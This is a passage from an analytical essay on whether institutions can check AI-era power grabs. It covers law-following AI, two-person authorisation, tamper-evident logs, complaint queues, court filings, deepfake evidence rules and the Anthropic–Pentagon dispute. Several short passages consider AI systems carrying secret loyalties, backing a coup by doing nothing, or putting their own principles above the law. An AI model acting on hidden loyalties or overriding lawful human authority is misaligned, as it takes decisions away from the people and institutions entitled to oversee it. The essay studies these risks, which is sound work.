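The alternative measure they examine is based on the probability that a person would attain each goal on a list if they pursued it. Under this measure, the colours matter only if somebody's goals include them. In random simulated environments, the measures gave the same best state only about half the time, so the choice between them matters.

Somebody also has to write the list of goals. If it includes low bills but not clean water, the residents may appear to gain power when the mayor sells the utility. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution of goals. If the only thing an agent could want is to be in a dead end, being there gives it maximal POWER. They prove that some states have more POWER than others for most distributions, but this doesn't determine which distribution is right for the town. A fair election also lowers the losers'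 chances of getting what they want, so a fall in some residents' measured power is not evidence of wrongdoing.

### Asking AI to defend the law as written

Legislatures and courts have already made many of the judgements that these measures leave out. The town could tell its AI systems to defend the law as written. That would be enough to stop a mayor who plainly lost the election and locked the doors, but other cases are harder.

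Suppose the law lets the mayor postpone an election for 30 days "when public safety requires it", and she does so after the attack on the pumps. A month later the pumps are safe but nobody has identified the attackers, so she postpones the election again, and then a third time. Software can check the dates and her signature. But if the AI accepts her word that safety requires the delay, she can renew it indefinitely, and if it makes its own assessment, the AI decides when the town votes.

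Now suppose the mayor dies and the town's charter makes the council's president acting mayor. That morning, five of the nine councillors had voted to replace the president, but one of the five took part by video. The charter predates video calls and counts only members who are "present". The old president and the new one both send orders to the town's systems. An AI that ignored them both until a court ruled would not be neutral, because it would help whoever already controlled the building. The same problem arises in Davidson's example of the loyal tenth, where the coup succeeds when the other systems do nothing. He told AXRP that once governments automate their administration and armed forces, they cannot avoid building in some answer about whom the machines will support.

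In a third case, the council proposes that its current members serve for life. Two-thirds of the councillors and a majority of residents approve, as the charter requires for an amendment. An AI that enforces the law as written must then protect the council from anyone who organises another election. An AI that refuses is putting a principle above the law, perhaps the principle that voters may not take the vote away from future voters. Many people hold that principle, and a charter could include it by forbidding amendments that abolish elections. Residents could still disagree about whether the ban covers an amendment to hold elections every 20 years.

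Even settled arrangements can have unclear legal foundations. Filan gave the deliberately silly example of the US Air Force. The American constitution provides for an army and a navy but doesn't mention an air force, and he said he was only 90% sure the Air Force was constitutional.

### What law-following AI leaves to courts

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. They worry that agents able to do expert work on a computer will also be able to do things that would be crimes if a human did them. An earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines a law-following AI as one that rigorously complies with a defined set of human-made rules. It interprets those rules with legal methods, as if they applied to it as they do to a person, and obeys them whether or not its user wants it to. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI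 Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that governments should verify that agents obey the law before entrusting them with public power.

The law normally imposes duties on people and organisations, and an AI agent is neither. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains that the proposal therefore treats agents as "legal actors", which can have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

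The proposal would restore part of a protection that automation removes. Clerks and soldiers can refuse to help a usurper, which was part of the case for premise 4, and drones built this way would refuse an order to keep the election winner out. The proposal would do little about a mayor who gains power lawfully, or about residents who lose influence without anyone breaking a law.

Davidson suggested that where the law is unclear, an AI could act as it predicts the Supreme Court would rule if the judges acted in good faith. Without this assumption, an AI that expected the judges to support a coup would support it too. When Filan said "good faith" is hard to define, Davidson replied that AI systems can work with vague terms, as people do. He may well be right, but premise 3 is about what a checker can confirm. In the disputed succession, the president whom the AI predicts would lose cannot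 test that prediction until a court rules.

Courts would therefore still have to decide what "present" means, whether public safety required the delay, and whether an amendment ending elections is valid. Until they do, an AI's prediction could justify refusing an order for a few days, but it would be a poor reason to do anything irreversible.

Anthropic gives its model Claude more discretion. Its guidance lists 14 considerations for Claude to weigh, in no particular order, including "the rule of law, justice systems, and legitimate authority" as well as political freedom and people's right to self-determination. A model that weighed these might refuse to protect the council that had abolished elections. But the town would then rely on a company's model to decide which authority is legitimate, and under premise 4, that decision belongs to human institutions.

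### Safeguards that a machine can check

Engineers can make power harder to abuse without defining abuse. One method is *two-person authorisation*. Its specification might require that the town's systems postpone an election or erase a public record only after two different officials have signed that exact order with their own digital keys. A proof could show that the software never carries out such an order without both signatures.

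This guarantees that one key is not enough. If each official has a 5% chance of going along with an unlawful order, and they decide independently, the chance that both do is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the mayor appointed both and they always act together, the chance is back to 5%. The proof also doesn't show who is using the keys, so an intruder who stole both could sign for both officials. Requiring a second signature can also block rightful orders, for example if an ally of the defeated mayor refuses to sign for her successor.

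Davidson applies a similar idea to AI. One company's system might control a military robot while another company's could shut it down, and each could search the other for secret loyalties. Software can enforce the shutdown rule, but finding a deliberately hidden loyalty is much harder, and he considers it a priority for technical research.

A *tamper-evident log* lets people detect changes to the record of what officials did. For each entry, the system computes a short code, called a *hash*, from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry therefore changes its hash and every hash after it. If the newspaper and the rival's party each keep a copy of the latest hash, they can detect later changes to any entry up to that point, provided that nobody can construct a different record with the same hash. The log doesn't guarantee that officials recorded everything, such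 as an order the mayor gave in the corridor, or that what they recorded was true.

Auditors can also verify a vote count. Suppose the mayor reportedly won by 5,200 votes to 4,800, and each of the 10,000 paper ballots has an electronic record. Switching one record changes the margin by two votes, so if she did not win, at least 200 records, or 2%, must be false. If the paper ballots are the ones voters cast, auditors who compare 230 randomly chosen ballots with their records would then have about a 99% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.98^230). This check doesn't show whether officials wrongly removed people from the electoral roll or whether the campaign was fair. In 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election because of problems with the campaign rather than the vote count.

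None of these safeguards would stop the council from ending elections, since its amendment could have two valid signatures, an intact log and an accurate count. They are much more useful against a sudden seizure of power. According to Singh, plotters win by making everyone believe they have already won. If the mayor announces a false victory, a verified count gives every clerk and police officer the same evidence against her, and each knows the others have it too. The count can stop her only if it is published while they are still deciding whom to obey.

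## What it means for an institution to keep pace

Premise 5, the claim that institutions can act in time, involves many deadlines besides the one for publishing a vote count. The town may have hours to recover stolen money, days to contradict a false claim of victory, and a year to refund an overcharge on water bills.

### Before the harm becomes permanent

An institution can be much slower than an attack and still succeed. Suppose a criminal uses AI to forge an invoice in ten seconds, and a water utility sends $200,000 to a stranger's account. A judge needs 20 hours to freeze the money, but the bank holds large transfers for 24 hours, so the utility gets everything back.

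The 20 hours are the latency. Whether that is short enough depends on when the harm becomes irreversible, and institutions can often postpone that moment. The bank did so by holding the transfer, and a court can order the mayor to preserve her records until it has heard a case about them.

Institutions can also undo harm, for example by refunding a bill or reinstating an official the mayor unlawfully dismissed. But a remedy may restore less than it appears to. If the town wrongly stops a family's housing benefit and repays it eight months later, the family may already have lost its home.

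Latency also depends on how many other cases are waiting, so an attacker who cannot act faster than the court can try to overload it. The judge who froze one account in 20 hours might need weeks if 500 requests arrived on the same morning.

### A queue with room for 100 filings

Queueing theory describes how a shortage of throughput turns into latency. Suppose λ filings a week reach the town's complaints office on average, and the office can decide μ a week. A new filing finds an average of L others ahead of it. Each takes 1/μ weeks to decide, and so does the new one, so the mean time from arrival to decision is W = (L + 1)/μ. When the queue is stable, the average number of filings in the office equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there, so L = λW. Combining the two equations gives:

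W = 1/(μ − λ)

The time therefore depends on spare capacity, the difference between what the office can handle and what it receives. For an office that can decide 100 filings in a five-day week, the results are:

| Filings per week | Mean time to a decision | Average number in the office |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | A quarter of a working day | 4 |
| 90 | Half a working day | 9 |
| 95 | One working day | 19 |
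| 99 | Five working days | 99 |
| 100 or more | No stable value | Grows without limit |

An increase from 80 filings a week to 95 is less than a fifth, but it quadruples the mean time to a decision. In this model, the chance that a filing takes longer than t weeks is e^(−(μ−λ)t). If harm becomes permanent after two working days, about one filing in 3,000 misses the deadline at 80 a week, and about one in seven does at 95. An office could therefore report an average of one day and still miss the deadline in about one case in seven, so the share of cases it decides before their own deadlines is a better measure of premise 5 than the average.

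Longer filings have a similar effect. If each one takes 20% more time to read, the office can decide only about 83 a week, and the mean time to a decision at 80 filings a week rises sixfold. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources linked a strain on a public service to AI. The paper classifies 60% of the cases as involving more requests, 90% as involving more complex requests, and half as involving both. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

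The formula assumes that filings arrive independently at a constant average rate, that one official decides them in order of arrival, that decision times follow an exponential distribution, and that nobody gives up waiting. Real filings often come in bursts, for instance after a news story, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts.

Real offices can also do better than the formula. They can sort cases so that a complaint about a poisoned well doesn't wait behind one about a parking fine, although sorting takes time and the total workload stays the same. They can hire staff or answer similar complaints together. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) describes another method, which the charity uses on WhatDoTheyKnow, its website for freedom-of-information requests. The site publishes each request, so other people can find the information there instead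 of asking again, and fewer requests arrive without anybody being turned away.

### Complaints to British public bodies in 2026

The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), now called the Public Service Ombudsman, is the last resort for complaints about the National Health Service in England and about UK government departments. PHSO's *Media FAQ* lists 7,743 complaints that required investigation in 2022–23. According to Beyond the Vote's *Main Estimates Memoranda for 2026-27* (2026), a summary of the office's budget request, the number was 64% higher in 2025–26, which implies about 12,700. The office expected to make 10,500 investigation decisions that year, about 30% more than in 2022–23 but about 2,200 fewer than the number of complaints requiring investigation.

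Complaints had begun to arrive faster than the office could handle them (λ > μ in the model). At the end of March, 3,428 complaints were waiting for a caseworker, according to a written answer from UK Parliament (2026). In May the office quoted waits of up to four months for complaints about the health service and up to seven months for those about government departments. By November, the Public Service Ombudsman's *Making a complaint* listed waits of up to eight months for both.

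The office's leaders told MPs in March that AI was part of the cause, according to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). When a caseworker rejects a complaint, a 20-page challenge may arrive half an hour later, often citing irrelevant laws. Complainants can now write such a challenge with almost no effort, but staff still have to read it, which takes as long as ever.

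Nobody has shown how much of the increase is due to AI. PHSO's investigations had been rising every year since 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *What are people complaining about?* reports a 33% rise in complaints about English local authorities, to 27,625, and attributes it to failing services and low public confidence without mentioning AI. Rosenbaum's *Generative complaints* finds a broad upward trend in monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies, but calls the evidence for AI's role circumstantial and anecdotal. The cause doesn't change the length of the queue, but it does affect which remedy would work. If hospitals are making more mistakes, a filter for AI-written complaints would hide the problem.

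More staff would help, though slowly. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Paula Sussex, PHSO Ombudsman and Chair on follow-up written evidence* (2026) reports that the Treasury approved money for extra caseworkers. But a new caseworker trains for ten months before handling cases alone. If demand grows by 25% a year, as the office forecasts, it will be about 20% higher by the time someone hired today finishes training.

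The office has therefore also turned more cases away. It scores each complaint out of ten for the severity of the injustice, access to justice, and any wider or systemic importance. When the system began in April 2025, a complaint needed a score of three to be investigated. In November the office raised this to four, which excludes, for example, a patient left in moderate pain by a delayed operation. In February 2026 it considered requiring a five but decided against it. That would have excluded cases such as that of a woman discharged from hospital with a kidney tumour who later died of cancer, which was an example of a four.

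Any institution can stop its backlog from growing by refusing enough cases, so throughput counts only the cases it handles *properly*. An ombudsman can sensibly turn away trivial complaints, but one that stopped investigating possibly avoidable deaths would not be keeping pace, even if its queue were empty.

A queue can shrink even when complaints surge. Legal Futures reports that the Legal Ombudsman received 14,259 new complaints about lawyers, up 36%, yet its queue fell from 3,275 to 2,767 over the year. Presumably many of the new complaints never needed an investigation. The Ombudsman still expected its queue to reach 4,939 by March 2027 because it had not received the budget it wanted.

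### Delay that does useful work

Some of the time institutions take is worth keeping. Sussex, the ombudsman, told the committee about an MP whose constituents ask why their complaints take so long. He tells them that they want the process to be meticulous, and "meticulous takes time". Most of the ombudsman's health cases need advice from clinical specialists, and hiring more caseworkers would not change that.

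One way to tell useful delay from waste is to ask whether an institution with unlimited staff would keep it. If the retired engineer accuses the mayor of ignoring safety warnings, the mayor needs notice of the charge and time to find her own records, and the loser needs time to appeal. Requiring the council to vote twice, a month apart, before selling the water utility defends against manipulation, because the delay gives residents time to discover that the notice about poisoned water was forged.

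The months before anyone opens the engineer's file do none of this. Old procedures can waste time too. One complainant waited in PHSO's queue, but the office then closed the case because the body concerned had not finished its own decision. When the complainant returned, the office put them at the back of the queue. People must also send complaints about government departments through an MP. The ombudsman wants to abolish this rule, but only Parliament can change it.

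AI can shorten the wasteful part of a delay, for example by sorting documents or finding duplicate complaints. But cutting the ten days that the mayor needs to prepare an answer would make the process less fair. The useful part of the delay therefore sets a minimum latency that more staff or better software won't reduce.

If the harm would become permanent sooner, the institution has to act provisionally, as the judge did by freezing the stolen money before hearing from the account's owner. This is acceptable when the provisional order is easy to reverse. The freeze only deprives an honest owner of the money for a few days. But an order silencing the mayor's rival for ten days is much harder to reverse if the vote takes place on the ninth day, so election deadlines are an especially hard test of premise 5.

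### Punishment after the event

An institution that acts too late to stop one attack may still prevent the next. Without punishment, an attack pays if the chance of success times the payoff, p × V, exceeds the cost, c. The prospect of punishment changes the condition to:

p × V > c + q × F

Here q is the chance of punishment and F is the attacker's loss if punished, in dollars. If the criminal with an expected return of $2,000 and costs of $500 also faces a 10% chance of a penalty worth $20,000, the expected penalty is $2,000 and the attack no longer pays. The prospect of a trial can deter the crime even if the trial would come two years later, provided that the criminal expects it. Delay does weaken the effect, however. The Italian legal reformer Cesare Beccaria argued in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that prompt and certain punishment deters better than severe punishment.

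Anonymity weakens deterrence more. If rented servers and false names cut the chance of punishment to 1%, the expected penalty is $200 and the attack is profitable again. A foreign attacker may escape punishment even after investigators identify them, because their government refuses to extradite them. The FBI blamed a North Korean group for the October 2026 theft from Binance, but US court orders have little force in North Korea.

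Automation creates a different problem because an operator's profits can grow with the number of attacks while the expected penalty stays the same. Suppose one operator's AI carries out 1,000 such attacks, each with an expected profit of $1,500, and the operator still faces only a 10% chance of one $20,000 penalty. The expected gain is $1.5 million, while the expected penalty is $2,000. Courts could increase penalties with the number of victims, but few criminals can pay a fine of several million dollars. An AI agent acting without an operator's knowledge has no money or liberty to lose, so the law would have to deter whoever deployed it carelessly.

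Deterrence is especially weak against power threats. A mayor who tries to seize control may go to prison if she fails, but if she succeeds, she will appoint the prosecutor, so she faces punishment only if institutions have already stopped her.

Late action works better when it can take away the attacker's gain. If the bank can recover the utility's $200,000, V falls to almost nothing, and the attack is pointless even if the court never finds the thief. Late punishment can also deter people who have a reputation, property and a future in the town. The political consultant who runs the chatbots for the mayor's rival may reasonably fear a fine and the loss of future clients, while a foreign operator running the same software has much less to fear.

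### Law that trails technology

Complaints about slow institutions long predate AI. In *Social Change* (1922), the sociologist William Ogburn called the delay between a new technology and society's adjustment to it "cultural lag". In one of his examples, machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers by about 1870, but most states did not pass laws guaranteeing compensation until the 1910s.

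David Collingridge described a reason for such delays in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can easily change how it develops but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and people's habits depend on it, and changing it is expensive. Faster legislatures would still face this dilemma, because part of the delay comes from waiting for evidence.

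The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argues more narrowly in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that new technology causes particular legal problems rather than making all law out of date. For example, an old rule may cover too much or too little, or it may be unclear how it applies. The forged invoice is fraud under laws that long predate computers, so a judge can act on it the same day. The town's charter is harder to apply to the councillor who attended by video. Regulating chatbots that tell voters carefully selected truths might require new legislation.

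Premise 5 requires institutions to adapt before the harm is permanent, which is a stricter test than whether they adapt eventually. In Ogburn's example, legislatures took about 40 years to adapt to industrial accidents, too late to help a worker who lost an arm in 1880. The example therefore only partly supports optimists, who reply that institutions have adapted to earlier shocks. Schmitz and colleagues support the optimists on public services. They judge the strain in their cases moderate so far and expect governments to cope, as they did with earlier surges such as mass campaigns of public comments.

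An institution's method of keeping pace matters as well as its speed. Schmitz and colleagues found that the quickest measures make it harder to submit a request. For example, Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. Redesigning a service to handle more requests can take years, so governments under pressure are likely to choose fees and limits, which deter poorer and less confident people most. If the town charged $50 for each complaint, its office might clear the queue within a month. But some of the people hurt by these judgements could not afford the fee, and the case for leaving the judgements to human institutions depended on those people being able to object.

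## Courts under AI-generated filings and evidence

American federal courts have little room to limit their work with fees or refusals. As Shah and Levy explain in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), the courts already charge $405 to open a civil case, but they cannot turn people away for lack of time, and only Congress can create more judgeships. If AI makes suing much cheaper, roughly the same number of judges will have to do the extra work. Those judges also have to tell real evidence from fakes and restrain a government before it finishes doing something unlawful.

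### More lawsuits from people without lawyers

Shah and Levy examined records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer was about 11% for two decades, but 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. There were 41,490 such cases that year, compared with an average of 23,210 a year up to 2022, while the number of cases with lawyers changed little.

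Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs. It was greatest in disputes where most of the work is writing a clear complaint, such as civil rights and consumer credit cases, and almost absent from patent and securities cases, which need expert work long after filing. This pattern fits the idea that AI has made complaints easy to write.

The new cases also contain more paperwork. A *docket* lists everything that people file and judges order in a case. In the 54 districts with full records, Shah and Levy counted the docket entries from the first 180 days of self-represented cases. By the second quarter of 2025, the total per court was 158% above its level before AI. Entries per case had risen by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of cases must have risen by about 87% (2.58 / 1.38 = 1.87). Entries per case also rose by 23% where both sides had lawyers.

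So far the courts have kept up, at least by the simplest measure. Self-represented cases finish within 180 days about as often as before the pandemic, and with similar outcomes. Judges dismiss about 63% of those that finish in that time, compared with 60% before. But these figures don't measure how carefully anyone read the extra documents.

It is harder to say how much of the growth is due to AI. Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, which suggests that it rarely flags human writing. It flagged 18% of the complaints from early 2026. With only 200 complaints from that year, the true share could plausibly be between 13% and 24%. The sample also includes complaints by lawyers and underrepresents people without lawyers.

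Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked only at self-represented plaintiffs and found that their share of federal civil filings rose similarly, from 11.33% to 16.94%. After an adjustment for false alarms, 13.9% of their civil rights and other statutory complaints that were not written on a standard form showed signs of AI drafting. First-time filers wrote a disproportionate share of the flagged complaints.

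If the old rate had continued, there would have been roughly a third fewer self-represented plaintiffs in the recent period, yet the AI-flagged share is less than half that. Some of the difference may come from people who edited AI text until it no longer looked like AI, or who asked a chatbot whether they had a case and then wrote the complaint themselves. Part of the growth could also have another cause. Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise, because everyone gained access to the tools at the same time, leaving no group without access for comparison.

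Their paper reports results only for federal courts, but they expect the effect to be larger in state and local courts, which handle over 90% of American cases. AI may instead make less difference there, because lower fees and simpler rules already let many people manage without a lawyer.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests, more hopefully, that AI may be helping people get to court who previously could not. Levy is less sure, because self-represented people still very rarely win. He told MLex, for *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that it is therefore unclear whether they are getting more justice.

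Wins are a narrow measure, however. The number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. A tenant who gets half her deposit back in a settlement has gained something from going to court. Some defendants may have settled only because it cost less than hiring a lawyer, but that was true of many settlements before AI. A court that treated the whole increase as an attack on its capacity would shut out some people with good claims.

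### Filing limits and sanctions

Judges can restrict people who abuse the system, for example with a *filing limit*, which bars them from filing further documents or requires them to get permission first. TechSpot reports an unusually blunt one from Minnesota's chief federal judge, Schiltz, who ordered that any further filings would be "shredded without any additional notice".

A filing limit saves time because nobody has to answer the next document, which is also why it is unfair. A man who has filed 30 hopeless complaints against his landlord may have a good case when the landlord cuts off his heating. Requiring permission to file is fairer than an outright ban because someone reads a page about the new complaint, but that reading takes some of the time the limit was meant to save.

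Courts have used *sanctions*, which punish misconduct within a case, mainly against filings that cite AI-invented cases. Bloomberg's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* cites a database that recorded 52 rulings on improper AI use in February 2026, up from two in February 2025. Software could check whether a cited case exists, because the check is quick and involves no value judgement, but deciding what to do about an invented case is harder.

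When a court punishes a lawyer for citations invented by AI, the lawyer's clients can suffer too. In November 2025 a federal magistrate judge in California found invented citations in a motion asking the court to approve a settlement over workers' pay. As Maatman, Noelle and Underwood explain in *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026), the judge ordered the workers' lawyer to pay $250, referred the lawyer to a conduct committee, and struck out the motion without permission to file it again. The workers, who had not written the motion, had to wait longer for their settlement.

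Courts can choose milder penalties. In *Maturin v. T-Mobile USA* (2025), an employment case, each side asked the court to end the case in its own favour as a punishment for the other. A magistrate judge recommended refusing both requests and imposing lesser sanctions on the plaintiff. This was more proportionate, but the court had to consider three motions to reach that recommendation. If AI makes complaints easy to write, it does the same for requests for sanctions.

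New York legislators are considering a bill that would ban AI tools from giving legal advice. The ban might reduce filings and shorten the courts' queue considerably, but it would also take away the only legal advice that some of the new plaintiffs can afford.

### The faked witness in *Mendones*

Invented citations are easy to check against the law reports, but there is no equivalent list of genuine videos. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, plaintiffs without lawyers asked the court to rule for them before trial. They submitted videos in which a woman named Geri Haas appeared to support their account.

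Judge Victoria Kolakowski became suspicious of two of the videos. According to the order that EDRM quotes, Haas's face showed no expression and the footage looped, while another video of her seemed to show a real conversation. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* quotes the judge describing the speaker as monotone and "generally robotic". At a hearing on 12 June 2025, one of the plaintiffs, Maridol Mendones, said that some of the witnesses in the suspect material were dead or that she could not contact them.

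On 11 July Judge Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions about the material and explain why she should not end the case. Mendones tried to blame Haas for one of the videos. But according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), the file's metadata indicated that it was recorded on an iPhone 6 Plus, which is too old to run Apple's AI features. Kolakowski dismissed the case on 9 September, and in early November she refused to reconsider.

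The dismissal came 89 days after the hearing, which was fast enough because the plaintiffs had gained nothing from the videos in the meantime. Kolakowski examined the videos closely, asked the plaintiffs to explain them, and compared their answers with the file, all without any special rule about AI. The penalty was severe because it ended the whole lawsuit, including any part that rested on genuine evidence. Under a lighter penalty, the plaintiffs could have lost the video and continued with the rest of their case, so faking a witness would have been a reasonable gamble.

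*Mendones* is weak evidence of how courts would cope with a good fake, because the fake in that case was crude and the plaintiffs' own statements helped to expose it. Devin Norder, a product manager at Meta, told federal judges in October 2026 that people can no longer tell the latest models' output from real footage, and that making it costs almost nothing (N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA*).

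Fabricated evidence is most dangerous in proceedings where courts act quickly. EIN Presswire's *National Center for State Courts raises alarm over AI-generated evidence* describes a Florida woman who spent two days in jail on a charge of violating a protective order after her former boyfriend allegedly used AI to fabricate text messages from her. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. In *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*, Jeffrey reports a Louisiana judge's similar worry that people will use cloned voices to fabricate threatening recordings and obtain restraining orders. Judges grant such orders quickly, often after hearing from only one person, because waiting for a full hearing could endanger a victim of violence. As a result, a judge may act on a forgery before anyone has examined it.

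### Genuine evidence that someone calls fake

Suppose a retired water plant engineer has a genuine phone recording in which the mayor says the pump repairs can wait until after the election. The mayor says it is a deepfake, and some jurors believe her because they know such fakes exist. Researchers call this benefit to dishonest people the *liar's dividend*.

Lawyers were suggesting without basis that evidence was fake before AI made convincing fakes easy to produce. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules for federal courts, cites a New York civil case from 2021. The defendant's lawyer told the jury, with no basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The jury found for the defendant, but the court overturned the verdict. In an earlier criminal case, judges refused to let the defence demonstrate how easily anyone can fake a text message,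 because nothing linked the demonstration to the messages in the case.

Detection software would not settle the mayor's claim. Suppose ten of every 1,000 recordings submitted to court are fake, and the software catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It would flag about 50 genuine recordings along with the nine fakes, so about 85% of the flagged recordings would be genuine. A flag would be stronger evidence if more of the recordings were fake, but courts do not know how many are.

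At present, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard. The engineer needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to conclude that the recording is what she says it is, and her own testimony that she made it would normally do. The committee has drafted an addition, Rule 901(c), which would work in two steps:

1. The mayor would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated the recording. Simply calling it a deepfake would not be enough. She might show that she was in another city that day.
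2. If she succeeded, the engineer would have to convince the judge that the recording was more likely than not authentic. Her own word would not ordinarily be enough at this stage.

This would protect honest people from empty accusations. It would do less for an engineer who has lost the original phone and cannot pay a forensic expert. If the mayor produced even a weak alibi, the judge might exclude a real recording. The alternative, letting the jury hear it under the present standard, would also help a forger whose target cannot afford an expert.

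### A rule kept in reserve

The committee has discussed the problem since 2023. Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* reports that in 2024 it chose to wait, reasoning that federal courts had handled forged evidence adequately for years. In 2025 it again held back draft Rule 901(c) but kept it ready in case the courts began to need it.

The committee published a separate proposal, Rule 707, for comment in August 2025. The rule would cover evidence that a party openly presents as AI output, such as a program's finding on whether two works of art are similar. Such evidence would have to be as reliable as an expert witness's testimony, even when no expert presents it. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* lists the main objections: the rule might cover ordinary location data and surveillance footage, it might force poorer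 litigants to hire expensive experts, and it would not address parties who deny using AI. In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft but decided not to publish it again yet.

The strongest reason to wait before introducing a new procedure for deepfakes is that few judges have had to deal with claims about them. In a survey by the judiciary's research centre, only 15 of the 931 federal judges who replied (1.6%) had dealt with a claim that evidence was a deepfake. A new procedure might encourage more such claims, most of them false. But the survey counted challenges, so it missed any fake good enough to go unchallenged. Erica Yew, a state judge in California, thinks AI-made evidence appears in court much more often than anyone reports.

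On 15 October 2026 the committee heard from outside experts in Boston. Shira Anderson of OpenAI said she did not expect a scientific way to detect AI-generated images in future. The committee appears split, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Neither rule is in force.

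The committee says it wants Rule 901(c) to be ready "without delay" if courts need it, but its recent work suggests that some delay is unavoidable. In June 2025 its parent committee approved seeking public comment on a modest change to the rule on using old convictions against witnesses. Only 15 comments arrived, nearly all of them favourable, yet the evidence committee took 11 months to recommend final approval. Rule 901(c) has never gone out for comment. If convincing fakes became common next spring, judges would probably have to manage for at least a year with the powers that Kolakowski used.

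### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, comes closer to testing whether courts can check a government than a forged video in a housing case does. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses" by 27 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later appeal ruling, says the company refused on 26 February.

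The government responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal trial court in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC (Anthropic, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first order |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump and Hegseth take the first measures against Anthropic | 0 |
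| 3 March | Hegseth makes a formal finding of supply-chain risk | 4 |
| 6 March | The Department orders staff to remove Claude within 180 days | 7 |
| 26 March | The California court suspends one designation | 27 |
| 8 April | The Washington court leaves the other in force but speeds up the case | 40 |
| 19 May | The Washington court hears the arguments | 81 |
| 30 July | The California court hears arguments on a final ruling | 153 |
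| August | The California court rules for Anthropic | 155 to 185 |
| 2 September | The 180 days for removing Claude run out | 187 |
| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the government, 2–1 | 210 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks for a rehearing | 228 |
| 18 November | The government opposes the request | 264 |

The government argues that the armed forces cannot depend on a supplier that decides which missions its product will perform, and the Washington majority agreed. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing things the Department considered authorised and necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does,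 not on its motives.

Anthropic replies that the law exists to deal with hostile foreign actors, and that the majority's reading could cover every government contractor. Its lawyer argued in May that if Claude didn't meet the Department's needs, the Department could choose not to buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Anthropic also says the government was punishing it for its public statements about AI safety. The California judge, Rita Lin, agreed that the parallel designation was unlawful retaliation. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she calls the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim".

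The two rulings apply different laws to separate decisions, so they do not flatly contradict each other. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case. Still, a company that wins one case and loses the other remains shut out of the Department's work.

Each side accuses the other of something like a power threat. The government says a private company is claiming a veto over the armed forces, while Anthropic says the government is using a security law to punish a critic. No checker could choose between these descriptions, and the judges disagreed. President Trump nominated both members of the majority, which may make the ruling harder for Anthropic's supporters to accept. But a Republican president also nominated the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, so the vote did not simply follow party lines.

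Anthropic complained that the Department had given it no chance to respond before the designation. According to its petition, as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports, the majority called such failings harmless because a response would not have changed the decision. But people ask for hearings because officials sometimes change their minds. The reasoning also matters beyond this dispute, because if courts excuse a missing hearing whenever the official seems determined, officials who have made up their minds will have less reason to hold one.

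### Interim relief and what it costs

Courts acted quickly at first. Lin suspended one designation 27 days after the first order, and the Washington court had refused Anthropic's emergency request by day 40. But final rulings took much longer, between five and six months in California and 210 days in Washington. In Washington, 129 of those days passed after the judges had heard the arguments.

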